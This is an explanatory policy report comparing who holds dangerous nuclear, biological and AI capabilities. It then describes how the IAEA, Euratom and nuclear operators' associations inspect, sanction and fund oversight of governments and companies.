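# How state-run nuclear programs, dispersed life-science labs and private AI firms shape the design of international institutions

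## Who holds the dangerous capability in each domain

International institutions have policed dangerous technologies since the 1950s, usually by treaty and one technology at a time. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, sends inspectors to nuclear plants to check that material is not diverted to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but has no body to carry out inspections. No comparable treaty covers advanced artificial intelligence (AI), although UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all spoken in favour of something like an IAEA for it. A more ambitious idea is a single international body with duties over nuclear, biological and AI hazards.

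An international body overseeing all three domains would have to deal with very different holders, meaning the governments, laboratories or companies that control a dangerous capability and could misuse it, lose it or cause an accident with it. The holders are mostly governments in the nuclear domain, mostly laboratories in biology, and a handful of private companies for the most capable AI. This summary is rough and needs numbers and some corrections.

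### Nuclear: governments and a few vendors

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimates that they had 12,187 warheads in total in January 2026. The United States and Russia own almost 86% of these warheads, and no company owns any.

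The hard part of making a nuclear bomb is getting the explosive material. This is either highly enriched uranium, which centrifuges produce by raising the share of the isotope uranium-235, or plutonium, which chemical plants extract from used reactor fuel by reprocessing. Kristensen and Korda list 23 significant enrichment sites in 14 states, 19 of them operating, and 18 reprocessing sites in 10 states, 12 of them operating in 2025. Most of the enrichment sites are civilian and make reactor fuel.

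A country's share of the world's enrichment capacity is a poor guide to the danger it poses. Based on that list, Russia's four plants account for about 44% of the world total. Urenco, a company with British, Dutch and German owners, has about 27%, China about 17% and the French plant about 11%, which leaves less than 1% for everyone else. That remainder includes the plants of India, Pakistan and North Korea, which all have nuclear weapons even though their combined known capacity is roughly a tenth of one percent of the total.

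Power reactors are more widespread. The World Nuclear Industry Status Report counted 411 operating reactors in 31 countries on 1 July 2026, according to *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight* (Green, 2026). Green campaigns against nuclear power, but *Nuclear Power in the World Today*, by the industry's trade body, the World Nuclear Association, gives the same number of countries. It also counts about 220 research reactors, which more than 50 countries use. Bangladesh has since joined the countries with power reactors. *Bangladesh's Rooppur 1 supplies country's first nuclear energy* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports a trial connection to the grid on 17 November.

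Very few firms sell reactors, and governments stand behind most of them. Chinese and Russian designs accounted for 94% of the reactors on which construction began over the past decade, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). The Russian vendor, Rosatom, is a state corporation, and OSW's *An uncertain future for Rosatom’s nuclear technology exports* (2026) notes that a weaker Russian economy would make the government less willing to finance Rosatom's projects abroad. China's main exporters, including China National Nuclear Corporation, are also state-owned. IntelliNews' *Russia and China dominate global nuclear power construction* names three vendors from elsewhere: EDF of France, KHNP of South Korea and Westinghouse of the United States. The French state owns EDF, and KHNP is a subsidiary of a state-controlled utility. Westinghouse is privately owned by two Canadian companies,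 the uranium miner Cameco and the investment group Brookfield. It filed in July 2026 to sell shares to the public, according to Enki AI's *Westinghouse Advanced Reactor Supply Chain, $80 B US Deal*.

### Life sciences: a count that nobody has

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes work at one of four biosafety levels. Level 4 (BSL-4), or maximum containment, is for agents that often kill and have few treatments, such as Ebola virus. BSL-3 is for agents that can cause serious disease when people inhale them, such as the tuberculosis bacterium.

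BSL-4 laboratories are expensive and conspicuous, so outsiders can count them. In 2023 the Global BioLabs project, based at King's College London and George Mason University, counted 51 in operation, 3 under construction and 15 planned. Most belong to governments or universities.

There is no reliable count of BSL-3 laboratories, which are one level below the maximum biosafety level. Estimates worldwide run into the thousands. Even the United States, which has the most elaborate rules, has had trouble counting its own. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that no federal agency knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had. It could give a number only for BSL-3 laboratories registered to work with "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that US law treats as most open to misuse. There were 1,362 of those in 2008,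 up from 415 in 2004.

The number of registered organisations is much smaller, at somewhat more than 200 according to recent annual reports of the Federal Select Agent Program, which keeps the register. One university can run many laboratories, so the number of holders depends greatly on whether we count laboratories or organisations. The register includes universities, state public health departments, federal agencies and companies.

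The number of laboratories worldwide that hold dangerous pathogens is unknown. No treaty obliges states to list all their BSL-3 laboratories, and many states keep no such list themselves. Even a complete list would not show which organisms each laboratory stores or what its staff do with them, because a biosafety level describes only a room and its procedures. Most dangerous pathogens also occur in nature, so a hospital laboratory can come to hold one by receiving an infected patient's blood sample.

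### AI: a few companies, mostly in two countries

Companies dominate AI development to a degree unmatched in the nuclear field. In 2023 firms built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024). A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. China has the next largest group, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Europe's one notable developer, Mistral in France, is some way behind.

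All of them depend on advanced chips, which even fewer companies supply. NVIDIA dominates the design of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the manufacture of the most advanced ones, and TSMC relies on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that a worldwide registry of AI chips could start with reports from just six companies: NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

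Models spread more easily than chips. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make it work, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy. The best of these open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the frontier by some months. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a published model's safeguards by training it a little further. So only the newest capability is confined to the handful of companies at the frontier, and no one knows how many people have last year's.

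### Where the labels fail

The labels "state-run nuclear", "dispersed biology" and "private AI" are approximations. Private companies own many power reactors, including most of those in the United States, and two German utilities own a third of the uranium enrichment company Urenco. In biology, the largest known weapons effort was a state programme, run by the Soviet Union, much of it under the nominally civilian organisation Biopreparat. A survey covering only academic and commercial laboratories would have missed that programme.

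AI companies stay private only as long as their governments allow it. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of other business, and the Biden administration used it in 2023 to require developers to report their largest training runs. China's laws go further, obliging companies to assist the intelligence services and allowing the state to requisition civilian property for defence. A frontier developer could become something close to a state programme within weeks, and an institution designed to deal with companies would then have to deal with a government.

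### Why the kind of holder matters to a treaty

A treaty binds only the states that join it, and a company ordinarily cannot sign one. An international rule therefore reaches a private holder through its government. The state ratifies the treaty and passes a law, a national regulator writes the rule into the company's licence, and the company complies or faces a domestic penalty. Any international inspectors enter the plant because the state has agreed to let them in.

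A state may never join the treaty, may join and pass no law, or may pass a law that nobody enforces. Some treaties try to address this by making states responsible for what their companies do. Klyman and Piliero cite the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which applies this rule to commercial activity in space, and argue that the same rule for AI would give governments a reason to supervise their developers.

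When a government holds the capability itself, it both makes the commitment and runs the plant, so it doesn't have to rely on another party to comply. But it is sovereign and can refuse to admit inspectors. India has kept all its reprocessing plants closed to IAEA inspection, and Russia does not make the plutonium it declares as civilian available to the agency, as Kristensen and Korda record.

Four design questions follow for anyone planning an institution.

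An institution's members are the parties that have rights and duties in it. In a treaty body they are normally states, though some other bodies admit companies. Bangladesh, for example, belongs to the IAEA and can vote at its annual conference, but Nuclear Power Plant Company Bangladesh Limited, which connected the country's new reactor to the grid, has no seat.

An international institution may inspect a site, a company, a government agency or a transaction. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) explains that the IAEA chiefly inspects civil facilities, such as power plants and research reactors, in states without nuclear weapons. The target of an inspection need not hold the dangerous capability. For example, TSMC trains no frontier models, but an inspector tracing chips might well start there.

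An international institution can be funded by its member states or by the companies it oversees. Member states can pay assessed contributions, which are compulsory and based mainly on national income. The United Nations finances its regular budget this way. Companies can pay a compulsory industry levy. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, recovers most of its budget from fees on its licence holders. A levy on a few rich AI developers is easy to imagine, but one on thousands of university laboratories is much harder to imagine.

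Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve those it oversees, or one powerful member, instead of its mandate. Before 2011, for example, Japan's nuclear safety agency sat inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the parliamentary commission that investigated the Fukushima accident concluded that the power companies had in effect captured their regulators. The industries an institution would oversee can also lobby before it exists, though this falls short of capture. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets.

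### How concentrated is AI, compared with nuclear technology?

Much of the writing on AI institutions starts from the nuclear example. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it. Whether those lessons apply to AI depends partly on whether an institution can find a small number of parties whose cooperation is enough.

Belfield thinks the supply of AI technology can be controlled, and more easily than that of nuclear technology, because fewer companies are involved. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states, controls trade in dual-use goods, which have both peaceful and harmful uses. Each good on its list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The companies at those steps are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.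 Frontier training has also become too expensive for academic groups and start-ups, so international oversight could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Brundage makes a similar point in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, comparing the single TSMC and single ASML with the nine nuclear powers.

The critics mostly accept that a few firms dominate AI now but deny that this will last. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) calls their dominance temporary because Chinese companies have every incentive to catch up. It adds that smugglers have already moved large numbers of NVIDIA chips into China despite export controls, and that better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware. More fundamentally, it argues that AI has no counterpart to plutonium or enriched uranium, an essential input that a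 few suppliers can withhold. Klyman and Piliero grant that computing power is scarce and that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of it, but they still describe AI as decentralised because so many firms build models and the finished software is so hard to contain.

Belfield argues that the chip supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build, and that several highly profitable near-monopolies within it have survived every attempt to compete with them. Chips also age fast, so a buyer cannot stockpile them and then ignore the sellers. But he acknowledges that his case assumes AI progress will keep requiring more and more computing power. If it stopped doing so, or if developers learned to spread a training run over many small sites, his proposals would lose much of their appeal.

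Some of this disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of actors. Belfield's 6 to 59 manufacturers make equipment and don't hold nuclear weapons or fissile material. Brundage compares two suppliers in the chip industry with nine governments that have nuclear arsenals. The gap narrows when similar groups are compared, since the nine nuclear-armed states are about as many as the five to ten companies Belfield counts, and four enterprises or states do nearly all the world's enrichment. On these figures, AI looks about as concentrated as nuclear technology among those who hold the capability, and more concentrated among equipment suppliers.

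The critics have a stronger case when it comes to smaller data centres and less capable models. Brundage, who likes the idea of an IAEA for AI, concedes that tracking the ten largest data centres or the ten most capable models may be feasible, but that tracking the top hundred would be much harder. A holder far from the frontier of an industry can still be dangerous, as the small enrichment plants of Pakistan and North Korea show. How far this applies to AI depends on whether the worst hazards come only from the newest models or also from those a generation older.

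If the concentration of AI is temporary, how long it lasts also matters. According to Belfield, the IAEA had existed for thirteen years before it had a model agreement for the inspections it is now known for. If the concentration of AI lasts through a similar delay, an institution could form around a few companies while they still matter. But if Chinese chipmakers catch up in five years, the founders of an AI agency would be negotiating with the wrong firms.

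## How the IAEA inspects nuclear programmes through governments

### From ownership to inspection

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US delegate to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy, presented the first American proposal for controlling nuclear technology. An international authority, rather than national governments, would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb, and would license and inspect the rest. The idea came from a report that Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had overseen for the State Department earlier that year. Its drafters doubted that inspectors could police rival national programmes, because a plant that makes reactor fuel looks innocent until its owner decides to make a bomb. If the authority alone could lawfully enrich uranium, any national enrichment plant would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

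The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, under which the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union opened its territory and gave up the chance to build its own. Baruch also insisted that no state could veto the punishment of a violator. Moscow wanted a ban on the weapons first. The two sides never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

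In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a more modest plan, an agency that would spread civil nuclear technology. Three states had nuclear weapons by then and others were planning reactors, so governments were unlikely to hand their plants to an international owner. The negotiators who turned his proposal into the IAEA added a duty to ensure that the agency's help was not used for weapons. Article II of the agency's Statute sets out both tasks, and the agency quoted it at the start of its early safeguards rules, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The Statute also lets the agency store and supply nuclear material, a limited version of what Baruch had proposed. But governments mostly preferred to buy from each other, and the agency's main security role became checking what they did with their purchases.

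### What a state agrees to

Most inspections now rest on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) and obliges every other party to accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection used to verify that nobody diverts this material to weapons. Each non-nuclear-weapon state signs its own comprehensive safeguards agreement, based on the IAEA's template, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call INFCIRC/153 after its document number.

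The parties to a safeguards agreement are the agency and the state. A company that runs a plant appears in it only as an operator or as a person under the state's jurisdiction.

The state begins by setting up a national system to account for its nuclear material. This divides plants into zones, called material balance areas, in which the operator can measure everything that goes in and out. Within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, the state must send the agency an initial report on all the material covered. After that it reports each month's changes on the same deadline, and sends a full balance whenever an operator takes stock. The arithmetic is that of any warehouse:

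material unaccounted for = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − closing stock found

A plant that starts with 100 tonnes of uranium, receives 50 and ships 40 should have 110. If the stocktake finds 109.9 tonnes, 100 kilograms are unaccounted for. Some gap is normal in plants that handle powders or gases because measurements are imprecise, so the agency states the amount unaccounted for and a margin of error for each area.

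The agency starts from the state's figures and checks them. Inspectors compare the plant with the design information the state supplied. On routine inspections they read the operator's records, make their own measurements, take samples, and use seals and cameras to monitor material between visits.

The template limits inspections quite tightly. On a routine inspection, inspectors have access only to the records and to "strategic points" that the agency and the state have agreed in advance. Inspection of a power reactor is capped at 50 days' work by one person. The agency must normally give a week's notice, or 24 hours at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, though it may carry out some routine inspections unannounced. The state can reject individual inspectors and send officials along with the ones it accepts.

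If doubts remain, the agency can seek a special inspection, which may go beyond the agreed points. The state must consent to the extra access, but the agency's Board of Governors can call on the state to act without delay if the matter is urgent. In 1993 the agency asked North Korea for a special inspection of two suspected nuclear waste sites. North Korea refused, the Board reported the country to the UN Security Council, and the inspection never took place.

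### What the Additional Protocol adds

In practice this system concentrated on the material that a state declared. Iraq worked secretly on a bomb while it had a comprehensive agreement in force. The IAEA cites the discovery of this work, along with later events in North Korea, as the reason for the Model Additional Protocol, a second agreement that a state can add to its safeguards agreement. The Board approved the protocol in May 1997.

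A state with an Additional Protocol must declare much more, including its uranium mines, every building on a nuclear site, and research on enrichment or reprocessing that uses no nuclear material. It must also report factories that make specialised equipment such as centrifuge rotors. Inspectors can ask for "complementary access" to such places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces for traces of undeclared uranium or plutonium. The protocol's managed access rules let a site shield secrets that are irrelevant to compliance.

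Inspection can extend to private companies that have no uranium, such as machine shops that make rotor tubes, because a government that wants to enrich uranium in secret needs their products.

The protocol also affects how much the agency can conclude. For a state without it, the IAEA can conclude only that declared nuclear material is in peaceful use. For a state with it, the agency can eventually conclude that all the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. In 2024, according to a table from the JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, 45 states had only the comprehensive agreement and 137 also had the protocol. The IAEA reached the broader conclusion for only 75 of those 137, and it was still checking for undeclared activity in nearly all the others.

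### A privately owned enrichment plant

Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), owned mainly by Japan's electric utilities, enriches uranium at Rokkasho in northern Japan for power reactors. It is a simpler example than Urenco's plants in continental Europe, where Euratom, a European inspectorate, has direct powers over operators.

JNFL weighs the uranium cylinders that enter and leave the plant, keeps the accounts and reports them to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, as Japanese law requires. The Japanese government then declares the figures to the IAEA. The plant's design information reaches the IAEA in the same way. Instead of sending the most sensitive drawings to Vienna, however, Japan can ask inspectors to read them on Japanese premises.

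Inspectors go to JNFL's plant, but they announce the visit to the government. They may not operate any equipment, so they have to ask the operator to move a cylinder. Access to the centrifuge halls was harder to settle because the machines are commercial secrets and their design would help anyone trying to make bomb material. In the early 1980s the countries with centrifuge plants agreed a compromise with the IAEA and Euratom that lets inspectors enter the halls a limited number of times a year, at short notice, mainly to check that nobody has rearranged the pipework to produce highly enriched uranium. The IAEA sends its results to the government.

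If JNFL secretly made highly enriched uranium, the agency would demand an explanation from Japan, and the Board would decide whether Japan had broken its agreement. The Board could then report Japan to the Security Council. The agency depends on the Council for sanctions because, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out, it has little power of its own to punish a state. JNFL would have broken Japanese law but no treaty, and only Japan could prosecute it or take away its licence.

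Something similar happened in South Korea, although there the material was held by a state research institute. In 2004 the government disclosed that scientists at the institute had enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier, and said it had not known. The agency still held South Korea responsible for the failure to report. The Board expressed serious concern but did not refer the case to the Security Council.

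Who runs a plant makes some difference to inspections. Under the template, how often inspectors visit depends partly on whether operators are independent of the national accounting system. In Japan, a regulator checks a private company's figures before the IAEA sees them. If the government owns the plant, that first check is weaker, and no higher authority in the country has much reason to punish the operator.

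In June 2026, for example, the IAEA's Board regretted that Iran had spent another year without remedying its non-compliance. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors into the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and that it refuses to discuss resuming inspections while the US president threatens further attacks. The agency has been unable to verify Iran's stock of near-weapons-grade uranium since the bombing. The only plant its inspectors have visited is the Bushehr power station, most recently in September 2026.

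### Members, and the exception for nuclear-armed states

The IAEA had 181 members in December 2025, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*, and all of them are states. They meet every year as the General Conference, but the 35-member Board makes most of the important decisions, including those on compliance. Wasil and colleagues write that the outgoing Board chooses 13 states with advanced nuclear technology for the new Board, and the General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, seeking regional balance. Much the same countries fill the 13 seats every year, though none of them has a veto.

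Advanced nuclear technology thus gives a state more influence over the agency. If the state also has nuclear weapons, it faces far less inspection. The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept any safeguards. They volunteered some, largely because countries such as West Germany and Japan complained that inspections would put their own industries at a disadvantage. Britain's agreement, for example, lets it exclude material or facilities for reasons of national security (UK government, 2018). By the JAEA's count, the agency applied safeguards at just ten selected facilities in the five countries combined in 2024.

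The other four nuclear-armed states are outside the treaty's normal arrangements too. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT and have older agreements that cover only particular facilities or items, according to the IAEA's statement for 2024, which Energy Jobline (2025) reprinted. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and expelled the last inspectors in 2009.

This arrangement fits the agency's main security task of stopping more states from acquiring nuclear weapons. It would be an awkward precedent for AI, because an AI agency that copied it would inspect everyone except the most capable developers, which are in the United States and China.

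### How the rules reach reactor vendors

The governments of supplier states control vendors such as Rosatom and Westinghouse through export licences, and the IAEA has no safeguards agreement with either company. The NPT forbids its parties to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards will apply to the material involved. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a stricter condition, that such a state must have accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material, not just on the imported reactor. Before an American vendor can export a reactor, the United States must also have a cooperation agreement with the buyer's government, and this agreement restricts what the buyer may do with the fuel afterwards.

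Export conditions give a country that wants reactors a commercial reason to admit inspectors, and they add little to the IAEA's costs. But the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are not legally binding, and its members have made exceptions when it suited them. In 2008 they exempted India after the United States pushed for it with support from France and Russia. All three countries had companies hoping for Indian orders. China joined the group in 2004 and continued building reactors in Pakistan, arguing that an earlier agreement covered them.

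Reactor vendors have also made promises. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, convened reactor exporters in 2008, and in 2011 a group that included Westinghouse and France's Areva adopted the Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct. The principles cover safety, physical security, the environment, compensation for accidents, non-proliferation and business ethics. Before signing a contract, a vendor is supposed to consider whether the customer's country has, or is working towards, a safeguards agreement and a functioning nuclear regulator.

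The principles are voluntary, and no outside body penalises a company that ignores them. Chinese exporters were not among the first to adopt them, which is a large gap now that Chinese and Russian designs account for nearly all new construction. A vendor's promises also matter less when a government owns it, because the same government decides on the export licence.

### Who pays

The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, according to *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027*. Almost all of this comes from members' assessed contributions, which the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) put at about €439 million for 2026. Of that, €172 million, or 39%, was for safeguards. Governments and plant operators also pay their own compliance costs.

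In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 in-field verifications across 191 states and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The IAEA counted slightly more verifications in 2024, at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, or a little over two visits per location. The safeguards budget comes to roughly €130,000 a year per location, including cameras, laboratory work and staff in Vienna. At that price, the agency's entire regular budget would cover fewer than 3,500 biological laboratories, though a laboratory might well be cheaper to inspect than a nuclear plant.

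The United States pays the most, with a base rate of 25% at the IAEA compared with 22% at the United Nations. For decades, a special formula known as shielding let poorer members pay only a fraction of their normal share of the safeguards budget, while richer members made up the difference. The agency began to phase this out in 2006. In the 2026 scale, 122 members still count as "shielded", but only the last of four groups gets a discount, and its members pay 88% of their base rate. A country in that group with a base rate of 0.01% pays about €15,200 towards safeguards instead of €17,200. The remaining discount should disappear in the early 2030s.

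Late payment is a much bigger problem. In *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026), a statement to the Board in June, the EU expressed alarm that the agency had only enough money to operate until mid-August. More than half of the members had not paid their contributions, including some of those with the largest shares. In a separate statement on the 2025 accounts, the EU put unpaid contributions at €124.2 million, nearly a third of that year's assessment.

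The United States and China together owe 45% of the IAEA's annual budget, and both increasingly pay late, according to *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* in The Korea Times. John Carlson and John Tilemann, who was once chief of staff to two IAEA directors general, note in the column that the only penalty for non-payment is the loss of voting rights, which applies only to members more than two years in arrears. A large payer can therefore cause a cash crisis without losing its vote.

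The budget is also shrinking in real terms. The G-77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries, complained in May that the draft for 2027 again left out the adjustment for rising prices. It estimates that this amounts to a further cut of 3.8%.

### Promoting and policing the same technology

Critics of the IAEA have long objected that it both promotes and polices nuclear technology. An agency that helps countries plan their first reactors has a stake in those projects, and it may hesitate to publicise problems that would deter other countries. The United States separated the two roles in 1974, when Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Critics make a related complaint about the IAEA's Board, where countries with large nuclear industries have reserved seats and help set the rules for their own companies.

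History partly supports the critics. When governments negotiated the INFCIRC/153 template around 1970, West Germany and Japan pressed for limits on inspectors' access, partly to protect the commercial secrets of their growing nuclear industries. One result was the restriction to strategic points, which was one of the weaknesses that allowed Iraq to hide weapons work close to buildings that inspectors regularly visited.

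The usual defence of promotion is that most members joined for it. A country with neither reactors nor bombs sees little benefit from inspections, but it may want radiotherapy machines, hardier crops or help in planning a power station. In February 2026 the G-77 asked for a budget that treats promotion as equal in importance to the agency's other main duties. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) went further and accused the agency of spending most of its regular budget on safeguards, which is wrong if the share is 39%. Its point about funding sources was stronger, because technical cooperation with developing countries relies on voluntary contributions, with a target of €98 million for 2027, whereas inspections draw on compulsory ones.

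The agency keeps its inspectors in a separate department from the staff who help national programmes. Its best-known failures appear to have happened because inspectors could not see enough, rather than because they went easy on commercial plants. Iraq's government hid its weapons programme from inspectors, and Iran's did the same until an Iranian opposition group exposed it in 2002, as Wasil and colleagues recount.

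Pressure from the governments that fund the agency looks like the more serious danger. Carlson and Tilemann call the American and Chinese delays "bullying behaviour" that could sway the agency's priorities. They have similar worries about voluntary funding, because donors choose which programmes to support. The agency planned on total resources of €759 million for 2026, more than 40% of which would have to come from outside the regular budget.

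## How Euratom and nuclear operators' associations deal with companies directly

The IAEA deals with a company such as Japan Nuclear Fuel only through its government. Euratom and the nuclear operators' associations oversee companies directly. The Euratom treaty, which six European governments signed in 1957, gives international inspectors legal powers over plant operators. American utilities set up their own inspectorate in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident, and operators in the rest of the world did the same ten years later.

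### What Euratom can demand of an operator

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) began work in 1958 and now has the same 27 member states as the European Union. The European Commission, the EU's executive, runs its inspections. Chapter 7 of the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) sets out the inspectors' powers and requires anyone who operates a plant that uses nuclear material to describe the plant to the Commission and keep records that account for the material. A company that wants to reprocess used fuel must also get the Commission to approve its chemical method. The IAEA has no such power to authorise what operators do, as Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the Commission, points out in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026).

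The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) sets out the detailed duties. An operator must send a full description of a new plant at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives. It must then report within 15 days of the end of each month, even if no material has moved. It also takes inventory once a year, gives notice before packing a large consignment for export, and reports any suspected loss without delay. Carriers and brokers must also keep records. If a plant's owner is outside the Community, the duties fall on the local management.

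The regulation makes an exception for very small holders. A member state can ask to group them if their combined stock does not exceed the equivalent of about a kilogram of plutonium, and a national authority then reports to the Commission for the whole group. So even Euratom works through governments when holders are small and numerous.

Euratom's inspectors have much wider access than the IAEA's, whose routine visits cover only agreed points. The Commission consults a state once, before an inspector's first assignment there. After that, the inspector has access at all times to all places, data and people connected with the nuclear material, as far as the task requires. State officials may accompany the inspector but may not delay the inspection. Operators know about most visits in advance, but according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency bulletin, 82 inspections in 2020 and 62 in 2021 were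 unannounced or came with at most 48 hours' notice.

If an operator refuses entry, the Commission can ask the president of the European Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. In urgent cases, the Commission can issue the order itself and get the court's approval afterwards. The state's authorities must then make sure the inspectors get in. The IAEA had no court it could ask for such an order when North Korea turned its inspectors away in 1993.

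The treaty also makes the Community the owner of special fissile material, which includes plutonium and enriched uranium. Unlike the ownership proposed in the Baruch Plan, this ownership is nominal, because the company that lawfully holds the material has an unlimited right to use it. It has mattered mainly in legal argument, as in 1978, when the Court of Justice reasoned that any loss or misuse of the material concerns the Community because the Community owns it.

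### Sanctions that the Commission has imposed

The Commission can punish a company without going through its government. In order of increasing severity, it can issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, place the company under outside administration for up to four months, or take away some or all of its nuclear material.

The Commission has seldom used these powers. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency bulletin lists eight sanctions between 1990 and 2006, seven of them warnings. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802* (2021) warned a Portuguese research centre that had failed to keep reliable accounts. The Commission did not take away material in any of these nine cases. Penalties may be rare because operators are careful or because the Commission is lenient, and the list alone doesn't show which.

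The European Commission imposed the heaviest of the nine sanctions on Advanced Nuclear Fuels, an American-owned fuel factory in Lingen, West Germany. According to *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990), staff mistakenly left a pallet holding about 147 kilograms of low-enriched uranium outside, next to the empty containers, in May 1990 and forgot about it. Three days later an employee saw the radioactivity labels, took the pallet's containers for empty ones, and changed the labels. An ordinary haulier drove the containers to Luxembourg airport, and they were flown to Seattle. The American parent company discovered the uranium in a routine radiation check, and the Lingen factory told the Commission the next day.

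The Commission accepted that this was negligence, not an attempt to divert uranium, but it considered a warning too mild. It placed the company under administration from 21 August to 21 December 1990, as the European Court of Justice recorded. The Commission and West Germany jointly chose the administrators, who could read any document and give any instruction to managers or staff, though only on safeguards. The company challenged the decision in court and lost.

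Sellafield, a government-owned British reprocessing site, was a harder case. Mahony, in *Commission to take UK to court over Sellafield*, reports that the energy commissioner accused Britain of breaking every commitment it had made since 2000, and that the Commission decided to sue the government for not providing adequate information about the site. In 2006 the Commission also warned the site's state-owned operator about poor accounting, although it did not find that any material had gone missing (European Commission, 2006). The company had four months to improve its procedures and another six to prove that they worked, according to The Irish Times' *Sellafield told its accounting 'not good'*.

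Taxpayers bear most of the cost of Euratom safeguards. The inspectors are Commission staff, so their salaries come from the EU budget rather than a levy on operators. The Commission also financed laboratories inside the reprocessing plants at Sellafield and at La Hague in France (European Commission, 2008). Operators pay for their own record-keeping. If inspectors ask for special services, the Commission reimburses the company at cost.

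### Why governments accepted it

Euratom's founders were short of energy and wanted American uranium. The United States, then the world's largest supplier, would export uranium only for civilian use and only if it could trace the material. Mildenstein adds that a common inspectorate was seen as a way to keep West Germany from building a bomb.

The same six governments had already put their coal and steel industries under a common authority in 1952, with a court to settle disputes, so inspectors with powers over companies were more familiar to them than to other governments. The court is probably the hardest part to copy, because its orders depend on national authorities that are used to carrying them out.

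Governments also kept their weapons outside Euratom safeguards, which do not cover material that a state is processing for defence or has stored at a military site. Otherwise, the Euratom treaty, unlike the NPT, does not distinguish between states with and without nuclear weapons, so the Commission inspects civil plants in France just as it does in Germany.

Euratom has authority over a company only while the company's country is a member. Britain left in 2020, and after a transition period a British regulator took over the Commission's role at Sellafield.

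### How American utilities inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it since. INPO is close to being a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry funds to set and enforce rules for its own members, usually under a public supervisor. But the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) supervises the plants, not INPO.

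According to INPO's chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, the organization has 22 members and a budget of about $110 million, funded mostly by dues based on how many sites and reactors each member has. That is more than $1 million per reactor, compared with the roughly €130,000 per location that the IAEA spends on safeguards, though INPO's budget also covers accrediting training and analysing equipment failures. About 375 people work there, some on loan from utilities, and INPO expected to borrow another 650 for short assignments in 2025.

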